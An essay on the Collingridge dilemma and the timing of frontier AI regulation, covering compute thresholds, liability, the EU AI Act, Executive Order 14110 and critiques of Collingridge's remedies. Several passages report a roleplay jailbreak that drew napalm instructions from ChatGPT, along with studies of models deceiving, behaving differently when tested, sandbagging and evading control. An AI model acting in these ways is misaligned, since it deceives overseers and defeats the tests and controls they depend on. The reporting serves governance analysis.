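# The Collingridge dilemma and the timing of frontier AI regulation

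## Rules proposed for the most capable AI models, 2021 to 2023

David Collingridge argued in 1980 that early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harms to justify control, and that by the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and costly. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, and frontier AI regulation, meaning rules for the most capable AI models, is a current case of it. Governments and researchers proposed the first such rules between 2021 and 2023, before any model had caused the severe harms that most worried them, and people still disagree about whether that was too early.

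### Frontier models and training compute

The proposed rules were for foundation models, which developers train on a very broad body of data, such as much of the text on the internet, and can then adapt to many tasks. GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, is an example. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used the narrower term "frontier model" for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It gave four examples of such capabilities: enabling a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons, spreading persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

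The definition includes the word "could" because the authors did not think any model in use in July 2023 had such capabilities. They wanted rules that would already apply when one arrived, since nobody could reliably predict which model it would be. (Of the examples, cyber capability has advanced the most since then. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law article by Ramakrishnan, cites an announcement by the AI company Anthropic that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.) The authors excluded narrow systems, such as a model built only to predict how toxic a compound is, because their makers can foresee the harms and more targeted law can deal with them.

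Under a definition based on danger, a regulator would have to assess a model before knowing whether the rules covered it. Lawmakers wanted something they could measure beforehand, and they settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This differs from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. To reach 10^26, the figure that later appeared in US rules, a developer would need about 10,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that this much compute would cost nearly $100 million or more.

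Compute has several advantages as a legal trigger. Training a model with more compute reliably lowers its error on the training task, and lower error tends to go with greater capability. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and the company renting out the chips can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny, and generally basing the choice of safeguards on other evidence.

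A compute threshold is still a crude filter. By some estimates, work done on a model after its main training run can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as more models pass it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 public models were above 10^25 operations by April 2025.

### Rules before release and liability after harm

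Ex ante regulation requires a developer to test a model, report the results and perhaps obtain a licence before releasing it. Liability applies through the courts after someone has been harmed. In the United States, it rests mainly on tort law, which allows injured people to sue whoever injured them. They usually have to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a company's researchers, while assessing a new model, prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. If a rule had required checks before release, an inspector might have examined the containment first. Tort law would instead make the company pay afterwards, if a court found that it had been careless.

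Liability law already exists, covers new activities by default, and lets courts judge each case on its facts without anyone having to predict the technology. Van der Merwe and colleagues nonetheless give it a supporting role. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the thief. Cases can take years. A company can pay only what it owns, so the prospect of damages gives it no financial reason to guard against a catastrophe that would cost more than that.

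These resemble the considerations that Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified for accident risks in general: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Developers of frontier AI know far more than officials do, which favours liability, while the size of the possible harm and the difficulty of tracing it favour rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should have the central role rather than a supporting one, because it addresses the core policy problem directly.

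Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks that nobody yet understands, though society relies heavily on them to find such risks. If that is right, a government that relies on liability alone while it waits for evidence may receive less of it. The strength of this argument depends on how much companies would investigate anyway, to protect their reputations or out of conscience.

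### From the AI Act proposal to Bletchley

Worry about advanced AI predates all of these rules. Anderljung and colleagues could cite work going back to 2016 on how to keep such systems under control, but that work mostly described research problems rather than draft laws.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), published that April, was the first big legislative proposal. It sorted specific uses of AI, rather than models, into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. This works well for single-use systems such as spam filters but badly for foundation models, whose developers do not know what thousands of customers will do with them.

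OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in under two months, according to Anderljung and Korinek's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024). EU lawmakers were by then revising the Commission's text, and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* describes two changes. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added provisions on AI systems with many possible purposes. In June 2023 the Parliament added layered rules for general-purpose systems, including foundation models and generative models such as ChatGPT. The Council acted within weeks of ChatGPT's release, which suggests that its drafters had noticed the gap in the Commission's text before the release.

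In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues published their paper, and the leaders of seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which required companies to report to the government on their most compute-intensive models. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by capabilities that the model has or could easily acquire. Its three examples (weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control) match three of the four in the July paper, and its interim threshold of 10^26 operations is a figure the paper had tentatively suggested. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

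Two days after Biden signed his executive order, the British government opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration set no binding rules, but the signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances.

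The EU's negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. It created a category of general-purpose models posing "systemic risk", and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong to it. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, which no model had reached by then, and it was low enough to cover models already on the market. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists an estimate of about 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4. With the compute of leading models growing roughly fourfold a year, the tenfold gap between the thresholds amounts to about twenty months of growth.

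### The July 2023 paper

The July paper had 24 authors. Some worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others at universities and think tanks, and they did not necessarily all agree with every claim. They argued that three features set frontier models apart from other software.

One problem in regulating these models is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error falls smoothly as developers add compute, but some skills have improved suddenly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers think these jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Anderljung and colleagues replied that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would have given warning.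 Their argument also rests on the new abilities that users find after a model's release. Anderljung and Korinek note that researchers had had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much it helped to ask the model to think step by step.

The next problem is misuse after deployment. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. In April 2023, one user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Developers often cannot tell which requests are harmful, because the same writing skill is useful for both a company memo and a propaganda campaign.

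Another problem is proliferation, because many more people could misuse a leading model than could build one. Training such a model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost vastly less. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites. The authors warn that their cases of rapid spread are not necessarily typical. Still, proliferation does the most to make the timing of regulation urgent, because a government can tighten the rules for a model that a company runs on its own servers but has no practical way to recall a file that strangers have copied.

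From these features the authors derived three building blocks for regulation:

- **Standards.** Experts, companies and civil society would work out safety practices, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and bringing in outside examiners. Governments could later make these compulsory.
- **Registration and reporting.** Regulators would learn what developers were building, through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
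- **Compliance mechanisms.** These run from voluntary certification, through an authority able to impose fines, to a licence for releasing a frontier model and possibly for developing one.

The paper's reason for requiring a licence to develop a model was that thieves can steal the model before its release. It noted that experimental aircraft in the United States already need a special certificate for testing.

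"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed that work on standards and reporting could begin immediately. It considered licensing warranted only where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and it warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The paper gave no test for when the evidence would be strong enough, so it left open the hardest part of the timing problem, which is deciding when to introduce licensing.

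The paper also lists objections to its own proposals. Acting too early could lock in rules based on an early and poor understanding of the technology. Compliance costs might fall on safety research and so worsen the problem. Regulators without enough expertise could end up serving the industry, licences could concentrate power in the firms that held them, and officials might keep expanding the list of dangerous capabilities. The paper still concludes that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action", because a regulatory regime takes years to build and AI was moving fast. Anderljung and Korinek later wrote that governments could lighten the burden if AI proved less risky than expected, and that policy could become more reactive if progress slowed, responding after more harms had appeared.

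### Premature, overdue or wrongly aimed

One view is that these rules were premature. The July paper provided much of the evidence for this view. It identified no model that was already sufficiently dangerous, and said that tests for one were not mature and that none of its possible legal definitions was satisfactory. Others think the rules were overdue. Anderljung and Korinek complained in January 2024 that an apartment building received more public oversight than a frontier model, and two years later Ramakrishnan still considered robust pre-release rules "urgently required".

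Other critics object to using compute to decide which models the rules cover. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls 10^26 an arbitrary number and argues that more efficient training methods will make any such threshold ineffective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects partly on the grounds that nobody has shown that a compute threshold separates high-risk models from the rest. Sara Hooker, one of the July paper's 24 authors, questioned compute as a measure of risk in 2024. Heim and Koessler replied that her criticism overlooks how limited the thresholds' purpose is. Their reply is a reasonable defence of using a threshold as a filter, but it is less convincing for duties that apply automatically once a model crosses it.

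A better trigger would address the complaint that the rules are badly aimed, but it would not settle the question of timing considered here, which is whether a government should act in 2023, based on forecasts, or wait for the harms to appear.

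## Collingridge's dilemma and his answer to it

Collingridge set out this timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He studied decisions about technology from the late 1970s to the early 1990s and wanted people outside the firms and ministries in charge to have more influence over those decisions. Much of the book is about how to escape the dilemma, but most writers who cite the book leave that part out.

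### The dilemma and the motor car

Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that the technology has or will have such effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. He thought the two conditions seldom held at the same time, and the dilemma follows from that.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, summarises Collingridge's main example, the motor car. In 1908, engineers and governments could easily have changed the design of cars and how people used them. They could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the effects on social life. Seventy years later anyone could list these harms, but changing the car had become very difficult.

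The British parliamentary record for that year supports the example, but it also shows that politicians already knew of some harms from cars and were discussing limits on their design. On 20 July 1908, one member of Parliament asked whether the government would warn manufacturers that it would stop registering cars capable of more than twenty miles an hour (Hansard, 1908). Another, Harold Cox, complained that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed road surfaces, and suggested banning from the highway any car whose engine could drive it faster than fifteen miles an hour on the level. Politicians did not know about the harms that Collingridge had in mind. A government can therefore have evidence of harm, act on it early, and still miss the problems that later matter most.

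### The dilemma as a formal argument

Collingridge never wrote the dilemma out as a formal argument. Croy, a philosopher, did so in two ways. One of his versions concerns the strategies open to someone who wants to control a technology:

1. Either they try to predict its consequences early, or they react to the consequences as these unfold.
2. If they try to predict, they fail, because such predictions are unreliable.
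3. If they react, they fail, because the technology has become rigid.
4. Therefore they fail, for one reason or the other.

Logicians call this form a constructive dilemma: (1) P or Q; (2) if P then R; (3) if Q then S; therefore R or S. It is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the three premises. Premise 2 is the knowledge horn, which Collingridge called the "prediction horn", and premise 3 is the control horn. People who hope for better forecasting reject premise 2. Collingridge rejected premise 3 because he thought people could keep a technology from becoming rigid. Croy rejected premise 1 because he thought there were courses between P and Q.

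In Croy's other version, a technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow. This version makes the argument's assumptions easier to see. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) identifies assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and observes that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. If a technology spends years in between, with its harms partly known and its design partly fixed, the dilemma has much less force during those years.

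Both of Croy's versions are also stronger than what Collingridge wrote. Their conclusion is that control fails, whereas he called it "difficult, and not rarely impossible". His weaker claim is easier to defend, and it allows for a remedy that makes late control less difficult, though still not easy.

### Why he gave up on prediction

In standard decision theory, a planner lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and works out how good each action would be in each state. The planner then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value:

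EV(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) × v(*a*, *s*)

Here p(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, v(*a*, *s*) is the value of taking action *a* in that state, and the sum runs over every state on the list. Collingridge thought that choices about new technologies were usually decisions under ignorance, in which nobody can write a complete list. A planner in 1908 would have left leaded petrol off the list entirely, rather than giving it too low a probability, and better estimates for the other entries would not have added it. Collingridge concluded that trying to escape the dilemma through forecasting was hopeless.

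He took his alternative from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can never prove a theory and should instead try hard to refute it. Collingridge's doctoral thesis, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making* (1979), extended this view to value judgements and then to decisions. He considered a decision rational if people expose it to criticism and keep looking for signs that it was wrong, even if no one can justify it as the best available. Since any decision may turn out to be wrong, decisions that are easy to reverse are especially valuable, and the thesis developed ways to measure how reversible a decision is. Popper had drawn a similar lesson for politics, which he thought should proceed by piecemeal reform. In a passage quoted at the start of *Popper's Proposal for Piecemeal Social Engineering* (2014), he urged people "to look out for our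 mistakes".

Many later readers treated the dilemma as a challenge to find the right moment to intervene, late enough to know the harms and early enough to prevent them. Nordmann (2010) objects in *A forensics of wishing* that this would require knowing remote outcomes in advance, which nobody does. He acknowledges that Collingridge envisaged continuing control that would keep the problem from arising, rather than a search for such a moment.

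Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reviewed the literature on responsible innovation, a movement to make research and new technology answer to public needs. They found many citations of Collingridge but little engagement with his arguments, with readers often stopping at the dilemma. Recent work on AI follows the same pattern. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) both state the dilemma only briefly, while *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) treats it as a reason to start building governance now. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) comes closer to Collingridge's argument by noting that he did not think the dilemma insurmountable, but it describes his answer only in general terms, as governance that adapts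 to new evidence.

### The remedies

An example makes his remedies easier to follow. Suppose a government wants to irrigate 100,000 hectares of farmland. It can build one large dam and a network of canals over ten years, or drill wells village by village, each taking a few weeks. Suppose also that irrigation will slowly make this soil too salty for crops, but nobody knows this yet.

Collingridge called a decision corrigible when people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage, which they can also undo quickly and cheaply. (In AI safety, the word describes a system that accepts correction from its operators.) The decision to drill the first wells is corrigible in Collingridge's sense because farmers in a few villages notice the salt after some seasons, and the government can then stop drilling. If the government builds the dam, the salt appears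 only after it has spent ten years and the whole budget.

Discovering mistakes depends on monitoring, which Collingridge defined as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". Officials evaluating the wells might check only whether they delivered the planned amount of water. Monitoring in his sense would also cover unintended effects and continue for as long as people used the wells.

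The next remedy is to choose systems that are easy to control, so that whoever runs them can respond to an error quickly and lose little in the meantime. Collingridge called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision the "control cost". When planners cannot estimate this cost beforehand, he advised them to prefer options with low fixed costs, because they will lose less if they have to abandon the project. Genus and Stirling point out that he meant controllability to be broader than corrigibility, and to include how effectively society can redirect a whole line of technology as well as how easily engineers can fix a particular fault.

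He also advised keeping options open by supporting several technologies that could do the same job. The government in the example might fund wells, rainwater storage and crops that need less water, so that it has alternatives if one of them fails. Keeping these alternatives available takes continuing effort, because unused ones tend to disappear as suppliers and skilled workers move elsewhere, and Collingridge called time itself a "powerful closer of options".

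Another remedy is to choose technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that a wrong choice makes little difference in the end. A planner can judge this by comparing the final outcome of choosing correctly at the start with that of choosing wrongly, finding the mistake and correcting it. The smaller the difference, the less it matters that nobody could tell beforehand which choice was right.

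These considerations led Collingridge to prefer many small units to a few large ones. He identified four signs of an inflexible technology: a long lead time, a large unit size, a high capital cost and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes in developing countries, the US space shuttle and nuclear power. Large units may be cheaper to run once they work, but if building them was a mistake, society responds more slowly and pays more to correct it.

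Collingridge saw making easily corrected decisions, choosing easily controlled systems and keeping options open as the same policy, and he admitted that it was expensive. He wrote that high controllability usually has to be paid for with "high control costs". This conflicts with his other use of the term, in which an easily controlled system has a low control cost. Here he seems to mean the price of keeping a system easy to change, which a planner pays whether or not anything goes wrong.

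Building small may cost less than Collingridge assumed. *Small Modular Infrastructure*, a study of industries such as transport, electricity and raw-material processing, found that what manufacturers learn from making many small units generally reduces capital costs as much as building larger units does. In electricity generation, the main operating advantage of large units was that they needed less labour, and cheap automation can remove that advantage. The finding covers industries whose products can come in small units, so it offers little evidence about a technology that works only at great size.

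### Why people do not change course

Even a small, cheap technology can become hard to change as it spreads, because people adapt other technologies to it, and changing it then means changing many of them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. In energy planning, he also described a "hedging circle", in which generous forecasts of demand lead to extra supply, which then encourages that demand.

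He also blamed people and institutions. He thought competition between firms or countries often reduced the number of options, even though it might seem to produce variety. Once the competitors all believe that the same technology is the future, they compete to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. Those with the most influence also become less critical of the direction they share.

Expert dogmatism was another obstacle. Large organisations and governments commission much of the expert advice on technology, and Collingridge thought this advice tended to be too optimistic, too technical and too close to the needs of whoever paid for it. The history of research on lead, which bears directly on the motor car, shows how this can delay the discovery of a mistake. In the 1930s Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment, and his findings came to determine a limit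 for safe exposure that was wrong. When a few experts dominate a field, few others can find their errors. Unequal funding and official secrecy make the problem worse.

Collingridge expected experts to disagree. He did not propose to find neutral ones, and he saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for a policy, as long as others could challenge them. In this he followed Charles Lindblom, a political scientist who had argued in 1959 that governments do better by "muddling through" than by comprehensive planning. Lindblom recommended relatively small changes to existing arrangements, which may add up to a large one. He also wanted the groups likely to be affected to take part and keep adjusting to one another, because this helps prevent the worst mistakes of central planning.

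By 1992 Collingridge was arguing that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. This fits badly with the rest of his advice, because a veto that lets an affected group stop a huge project before it starts also lets a group that profits from an existing technology block attempts to correct it. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups could gain real influence over the decision.

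### Croy's objections

Croy agreed that corrigibility was important, but he thought Collingridge had removed the grounds for choosing it when he gave up on prediction.

His first objection is that the cost of keeping a decision corrigible depends on three things nobody can estimate early in a technology's life: the cost of monitoring, the cost of errors and the time needed to correct them. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring the air or the damage the pollution would do. A developer cannot spend the whole budget on finding and fixing errors, and Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend.

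Croy also denied that a planner can keep more options open simply by choosing carefully. Every choice closes some options and opens others, and the number available is always practically infinite. People want a larger number of desirable options, which they can often identify in retrospect. Identifying them beforehand would require the kind of prediction that Collingridge ruled out.

The most damaging objection is that mistakes, even if inevitable, may be rare or trivial. A simple inequality shows what is at stake. Let *c* be the extra price of a flexible design, *p* the chance of a serious mistake, and *s* the amount that flexibility would save if the mistake happened. Flexibility is worth buying when

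*p* × *s* > *c*

If a flexible design costs an extra $10 million and would save $200 million after a mistake, it is worth buying only if the chance of a mistake is above 5%. A planner who knows neither the chance of a mistake nor the savings cannot tell whether flexibility is worth the cost. Croy adds that flexibility can get in the way of urgent goals, such as finding a cure for AIDS, and that a less flexible approach may then be equally or more reasonable. He argues that a planner in complete ignorance might as well choose at random.

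### How far Collingridge can reply

Collingridge had anticipated part of this criticism in *Critical Decision Making* (1982). He asked the reader to imagine someone choosing which of two systems to steer through an unpredictable environment. They cannot compare the pay-offs, because these depend on how each system will interact with its surroundings, but they can study how quickly and cheaply each system responds to the controls. He concluded that flexibility is "to be judged from the system itself", without any forecast of the environment.

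This answers the question of how to compare designs. Before anyone drills a well or builds a dam, an engineer can say which takes longer to build, which costs more and which depends on specialised infrastructure. If two designs promise the same benefits at the same cost, a planner has reason to choose the more flexible one, since it does as well if nothing goes wrong and better if something does. So a planner who doesn't know what will happen has a reasonable alternative to choosing at random. Collingridge can also answer the point about counting options, because a planner can estimate the cost of returning to the starting position without counting all the possibilities that each choice opens.

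His reply does not show how much more to pay for a flexible design. Croy objects that technologies are developed to achieve goals at a reasonable cost, and that nobody can judge whether they do so by examining the system alone. The best answer available to Collingridge comes from his case studies. As Genus and Stirling explain, he thought people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar past decisions, even when they knew little about how the new technology would work. If large, slow, capital-intensive projects have often gone wrong at great expense, a planner has some idea of *p* and *s* for the next one. This is a form of prediction, so Collingridge would have to concede Croy's main point, but the planner only has to predict that something is likely to go wrong, not what it will be.

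The reply also covers only half of his own definition. An engineer can judge from a design how quickly people could repair a mistake, but whether they would discover it depends on what the technology does in the world and whether anyone is looking for the mistake. In 1908, a minister with complete power over car design would have been watching for dust and might have missed other harms. When a technology's harms are slow or hard to trace, designing for easy repair is of limited use without broad monitoring, and somebody has to decide what to monitor.

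Croy's solution was to treat knowledge as a matter of degree. People in 1990 could not foresee everything about the electric car, but they could foresee far more than anyone in 1908 could about the car. When knowledge is scarce, he recommended pursuing a variety of designs and making sure that some are corrigible. As predictions improve, developers can concentrate on fewer designs. He applied this to computers in education, where he wanted developers to put as much effort into software that helped teachers make decisions as into software that made decisions for them. Experience with earlier teaching machines had revealed some of the risks, and human teachers could adapt when something went wrong. He also recommended slow development and early monitoring, which is close to Collingridge's advice. The two disagree mainly about whether justifying this advice requires some degree of prediction.

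Other critics think the remedies would prevent too much. Liebert and Schmidt warn that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether. Genus and Stirling say that problems such as climate change seem to require large, rapid changes, which do not fit easily with a policy of small steps. They suggest that many small steps can sometimes add up to a transformation, but admit that the tension remains.

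### Technology and society

Critics have also called Collingridge an "externalist", meaning that he treated technology as something separate from society, which a controller adjusts from outside. Liebert and Schmidt compare this to an engineer's view of a machine tool. But researchers, firms, users and officials influence a technology throughout its development, so there may be no single point at which society gains or loses control of it.

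Collingridge answered in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". His work on experts and competition supports this, since it explains rigidity partly by what people believe and whom they fund. The criticism applies better to the dilemma itself and to the 1982 image of a person steering a system. It weakens any use of the dilemma that depends on a sharp division between early and late, but it has little effect on the advice to make mistakes easy to find and cheap to correct.

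### Applying the remedy to rules

Collingridge wrote mainly about technologies, but his 1979 thesis recommends making decisions of every kind reversible, and a law is a decision that may prove mistaken. Rules can also become entrenched, because companies invest in meeting them, officials build careers on enforcing them, and licensed firms may come to value the barrier against competitors. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes flexible regulation and early prediction of possible futures as ways out of the dilemma, but Collingridge would have accepted only flexible regulation.

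His criteria favour rules whose failures soon become visible and which a government can change without great expense. They apply equally to a decision not to regulate, which is corrigible only if officials would soon notice the mistake and could still do something about the harm. A government can largely undo an unnecessary reporting duty by repealing it, but if it waits too long to protect the files of a dangerous model, it may be unable to recover copies already taken.

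Changing a rule also requires an institution that can act on what it learns. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national control over AI, lists the requirements: a way to record evidence against a decision, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the practical power to carry it out. An advisory panel falls short if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment. An institution that meets these conditions may still keep its original decision if it documents its reasons and can revise the decision later.

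## Whether the dilemma's two premises hold for frontier AI

Collingridge drew the dilemma from technologies such as the car and nuclear power, and its premises need not hold for every technology. People sometimes understand a harm before anyone builds the technology that causes it, and some technologies stay easy to change after decades of use. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* likewise treats the dilemma as a product of human decisions and institutions rather than a feature of all technology. Whether it applies to frontier AI is therefore largely a question of fact.

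In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) approached that question by separating knowledge conditions from control conditions. Knowledge conditions concern whether people understand the risks, and which activities affect them and how, well enough to judge what an intervention would do and cost. Control conditions concern whether a government has the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to carry out the intervention. Parson then reviewed about forty years of mostly environmental and safety regulation and described three kinds of risk that governments had managed well and three that they had managed badly. He warned that these kinds overlap and do not cover every case.

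### Risks that governments managed well

Most of the successes involved new technologies that did harm in familiar ways. Engineers may not fully understand a new industrial process, but if it burns coal they can calculate its emissions, and scientists already know where the pollution goes and what it does. Regulation still tends to arrive late, because the industry fights it and often wins at first. As the industry grows, it becomes harder to argue that the pollution is too small to matter, and as cleaner methods improve, it becomes harder to argue that control is impossible. Parson counts this as success only where the environment can survive the delay.

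Civil aviation's risks were harder to foresee but easier to control. Nobody can predict every way such a complex system might fail, and severe accidents are too rare for most operators to learn from their own. The industry compensates with backup systems, training and careful procedures. Because aircraft are highly standardised and run by competent organisations, lessons spread quickly, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Parson puts civilian nuclear power in the same group, although Collingridge had thought it the clearest example of his dilemma.

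The remaining successes came from scientific research, including recombinant DNA. Before physicists started new particle colliders at Brookhaven and CERN, a few experts thought a collision might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, and that this risk deserved serious assessment. Past experience could not settle the question. But there were only two such machines, both publicly funded, and the researchers formed a small community that could debate the risk thoroughly. They went ahead after the assessment, and no disaster occurred. Parson admits that this may have been good risk management or just luck.

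### Risks that governments managed badly

The hardest environmental disputes began when scientists discovered a new way for something to cause harm. In the 1970s, Molina and Rowland discovered that chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals once thought harmless, could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists need time to check such a claim, and meanwhile companies whose products are at stake join the argument. Parson concludes that a new mechanism of harm is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology. For example, governments had ways to limit car exhaust gases once they understood them, but nobody understood how those gases formed smog until Haagen-Smit's work in Los Angeles in the 1950s.

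Other risks depend mainly on how people respond to a technology. A smartphone affects road safety only when someone uses it while driving, so a government that wants to prevent the accidents has to reach millions of drivers. People's responses can also reduce the benefits of even simple improvements. When cars use less fuel, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel saving.

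The last group consists of weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many different activities. Legislators tried to ban cloning, for example, but defined what was banned so clumsily that researchers easily got around the restrictions. Parson puts artificial intelligence in this group, along with nanotechnology, synthetic biology and several others.

He was writing before foundation models existed, and the 2023 definitions were narrower than "AI". Developers can at least tell whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. But his warning about fixed boundaries has proved apt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes inference-time scaling, in which a model does more computation while answering a question. Developers can use it to make a model more capable without using more training compute, so a threshold based on training compute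 doesn't capture the improvement.

A frontier model is also general-purpose by definition, and its possible harms fall under several of Parson's headings. It makes more sense to ask whether the dilemma's premises hold for each harm than whether they hold for AI as a whole.

### What people knew in 2023

Some of the feared harms, such as hacking and fraud, had existed for decades, and the law already dealt with them. *Architecture Without an Architect?* argues that AI mostly speeds up and changes activities that existing legal systems can reach, unlike the early internet or space travel, which opened new territory. It also cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 as an early law that reached too far because, read literally, it threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse.

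Intrusion and fraud are fairly close to Parson's case of a new technology with a familiar mechanism. But pollution was manageable partly because regulators could estimate a plant's emissions from the amount of coal it burned, and nobody had a way to estimate the expected number of break-ins from a model's training compute. The statistics are still poor. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of scams, fraud and blackmail using AI, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

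In 2023, researchers could explain how models might come to act against their instructions, but they had little evidence of it from real use. Developers train a model on a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word, that captures only part of what they want, so the model may learn behavior they did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models gave false information to complete a task, behaved differently in training and in deployment, or underperformed when tested. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add that a model that produces insecure code also tends to give malicious advice in unrelated conversations. Evidence from outside the laboratory came in 2026, when Anthropic reported in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

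This is a new mechanism of harm in Parson's sense. In the ozone case, chemists discovered the danger of chlorofluorocarbons when industry was already using them on a large scale, but AI researchers described the danger of uncontrolled models before anyone had built a model capable of much. Collingridge's planner in 1908 did not have leaded petrol on the list of possible outcomes. The July 2023 paper listed models evading human control, but without a probability or a date. So for the harms that people most feared in 2023, the strict version of Collingridge's knowledge horn, in which nobody can complete the list, is false. A weaker version is true, because nobody could say how likely these harms were or when they might occur.

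The strict version fits harms that were missing from the paper's examples. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and about 0.07%, which they put at roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. These figures do not show that chatbots cause such crises, since people who are already vulnerable also tend to use AI more heavily. Finding out whether chatbots do would take long-term studies, which hardly exist. As with smartphones, the effect depends on how people respond to the product, and researchers could not observe that response on a large scale until it was popular.

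### How far developers can forecast capabilities

A government that wanted to know more before acting could ask developers what their next model would be able to do. Before training starts, developers can predict its loss, meaning its average error on the training task. Kolt and colleagues describe the relationship between loss and compute as a power law, which in its simplest form is

L = a × C^(−b)

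Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that developers estimate from smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would reduce the loss by about 11%.

Nobody can work out from a loss figure whether the model will be able to attack a hospital's network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, this kind of extrapolation still can't predict the sudden jumps in ability that the July 2023 paper warned about. Expert intuition has also been unreliable. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted that the problems in a test called FrontierMath would remain hard for AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of them, and OpenAI's o3 then solved more than 25%.

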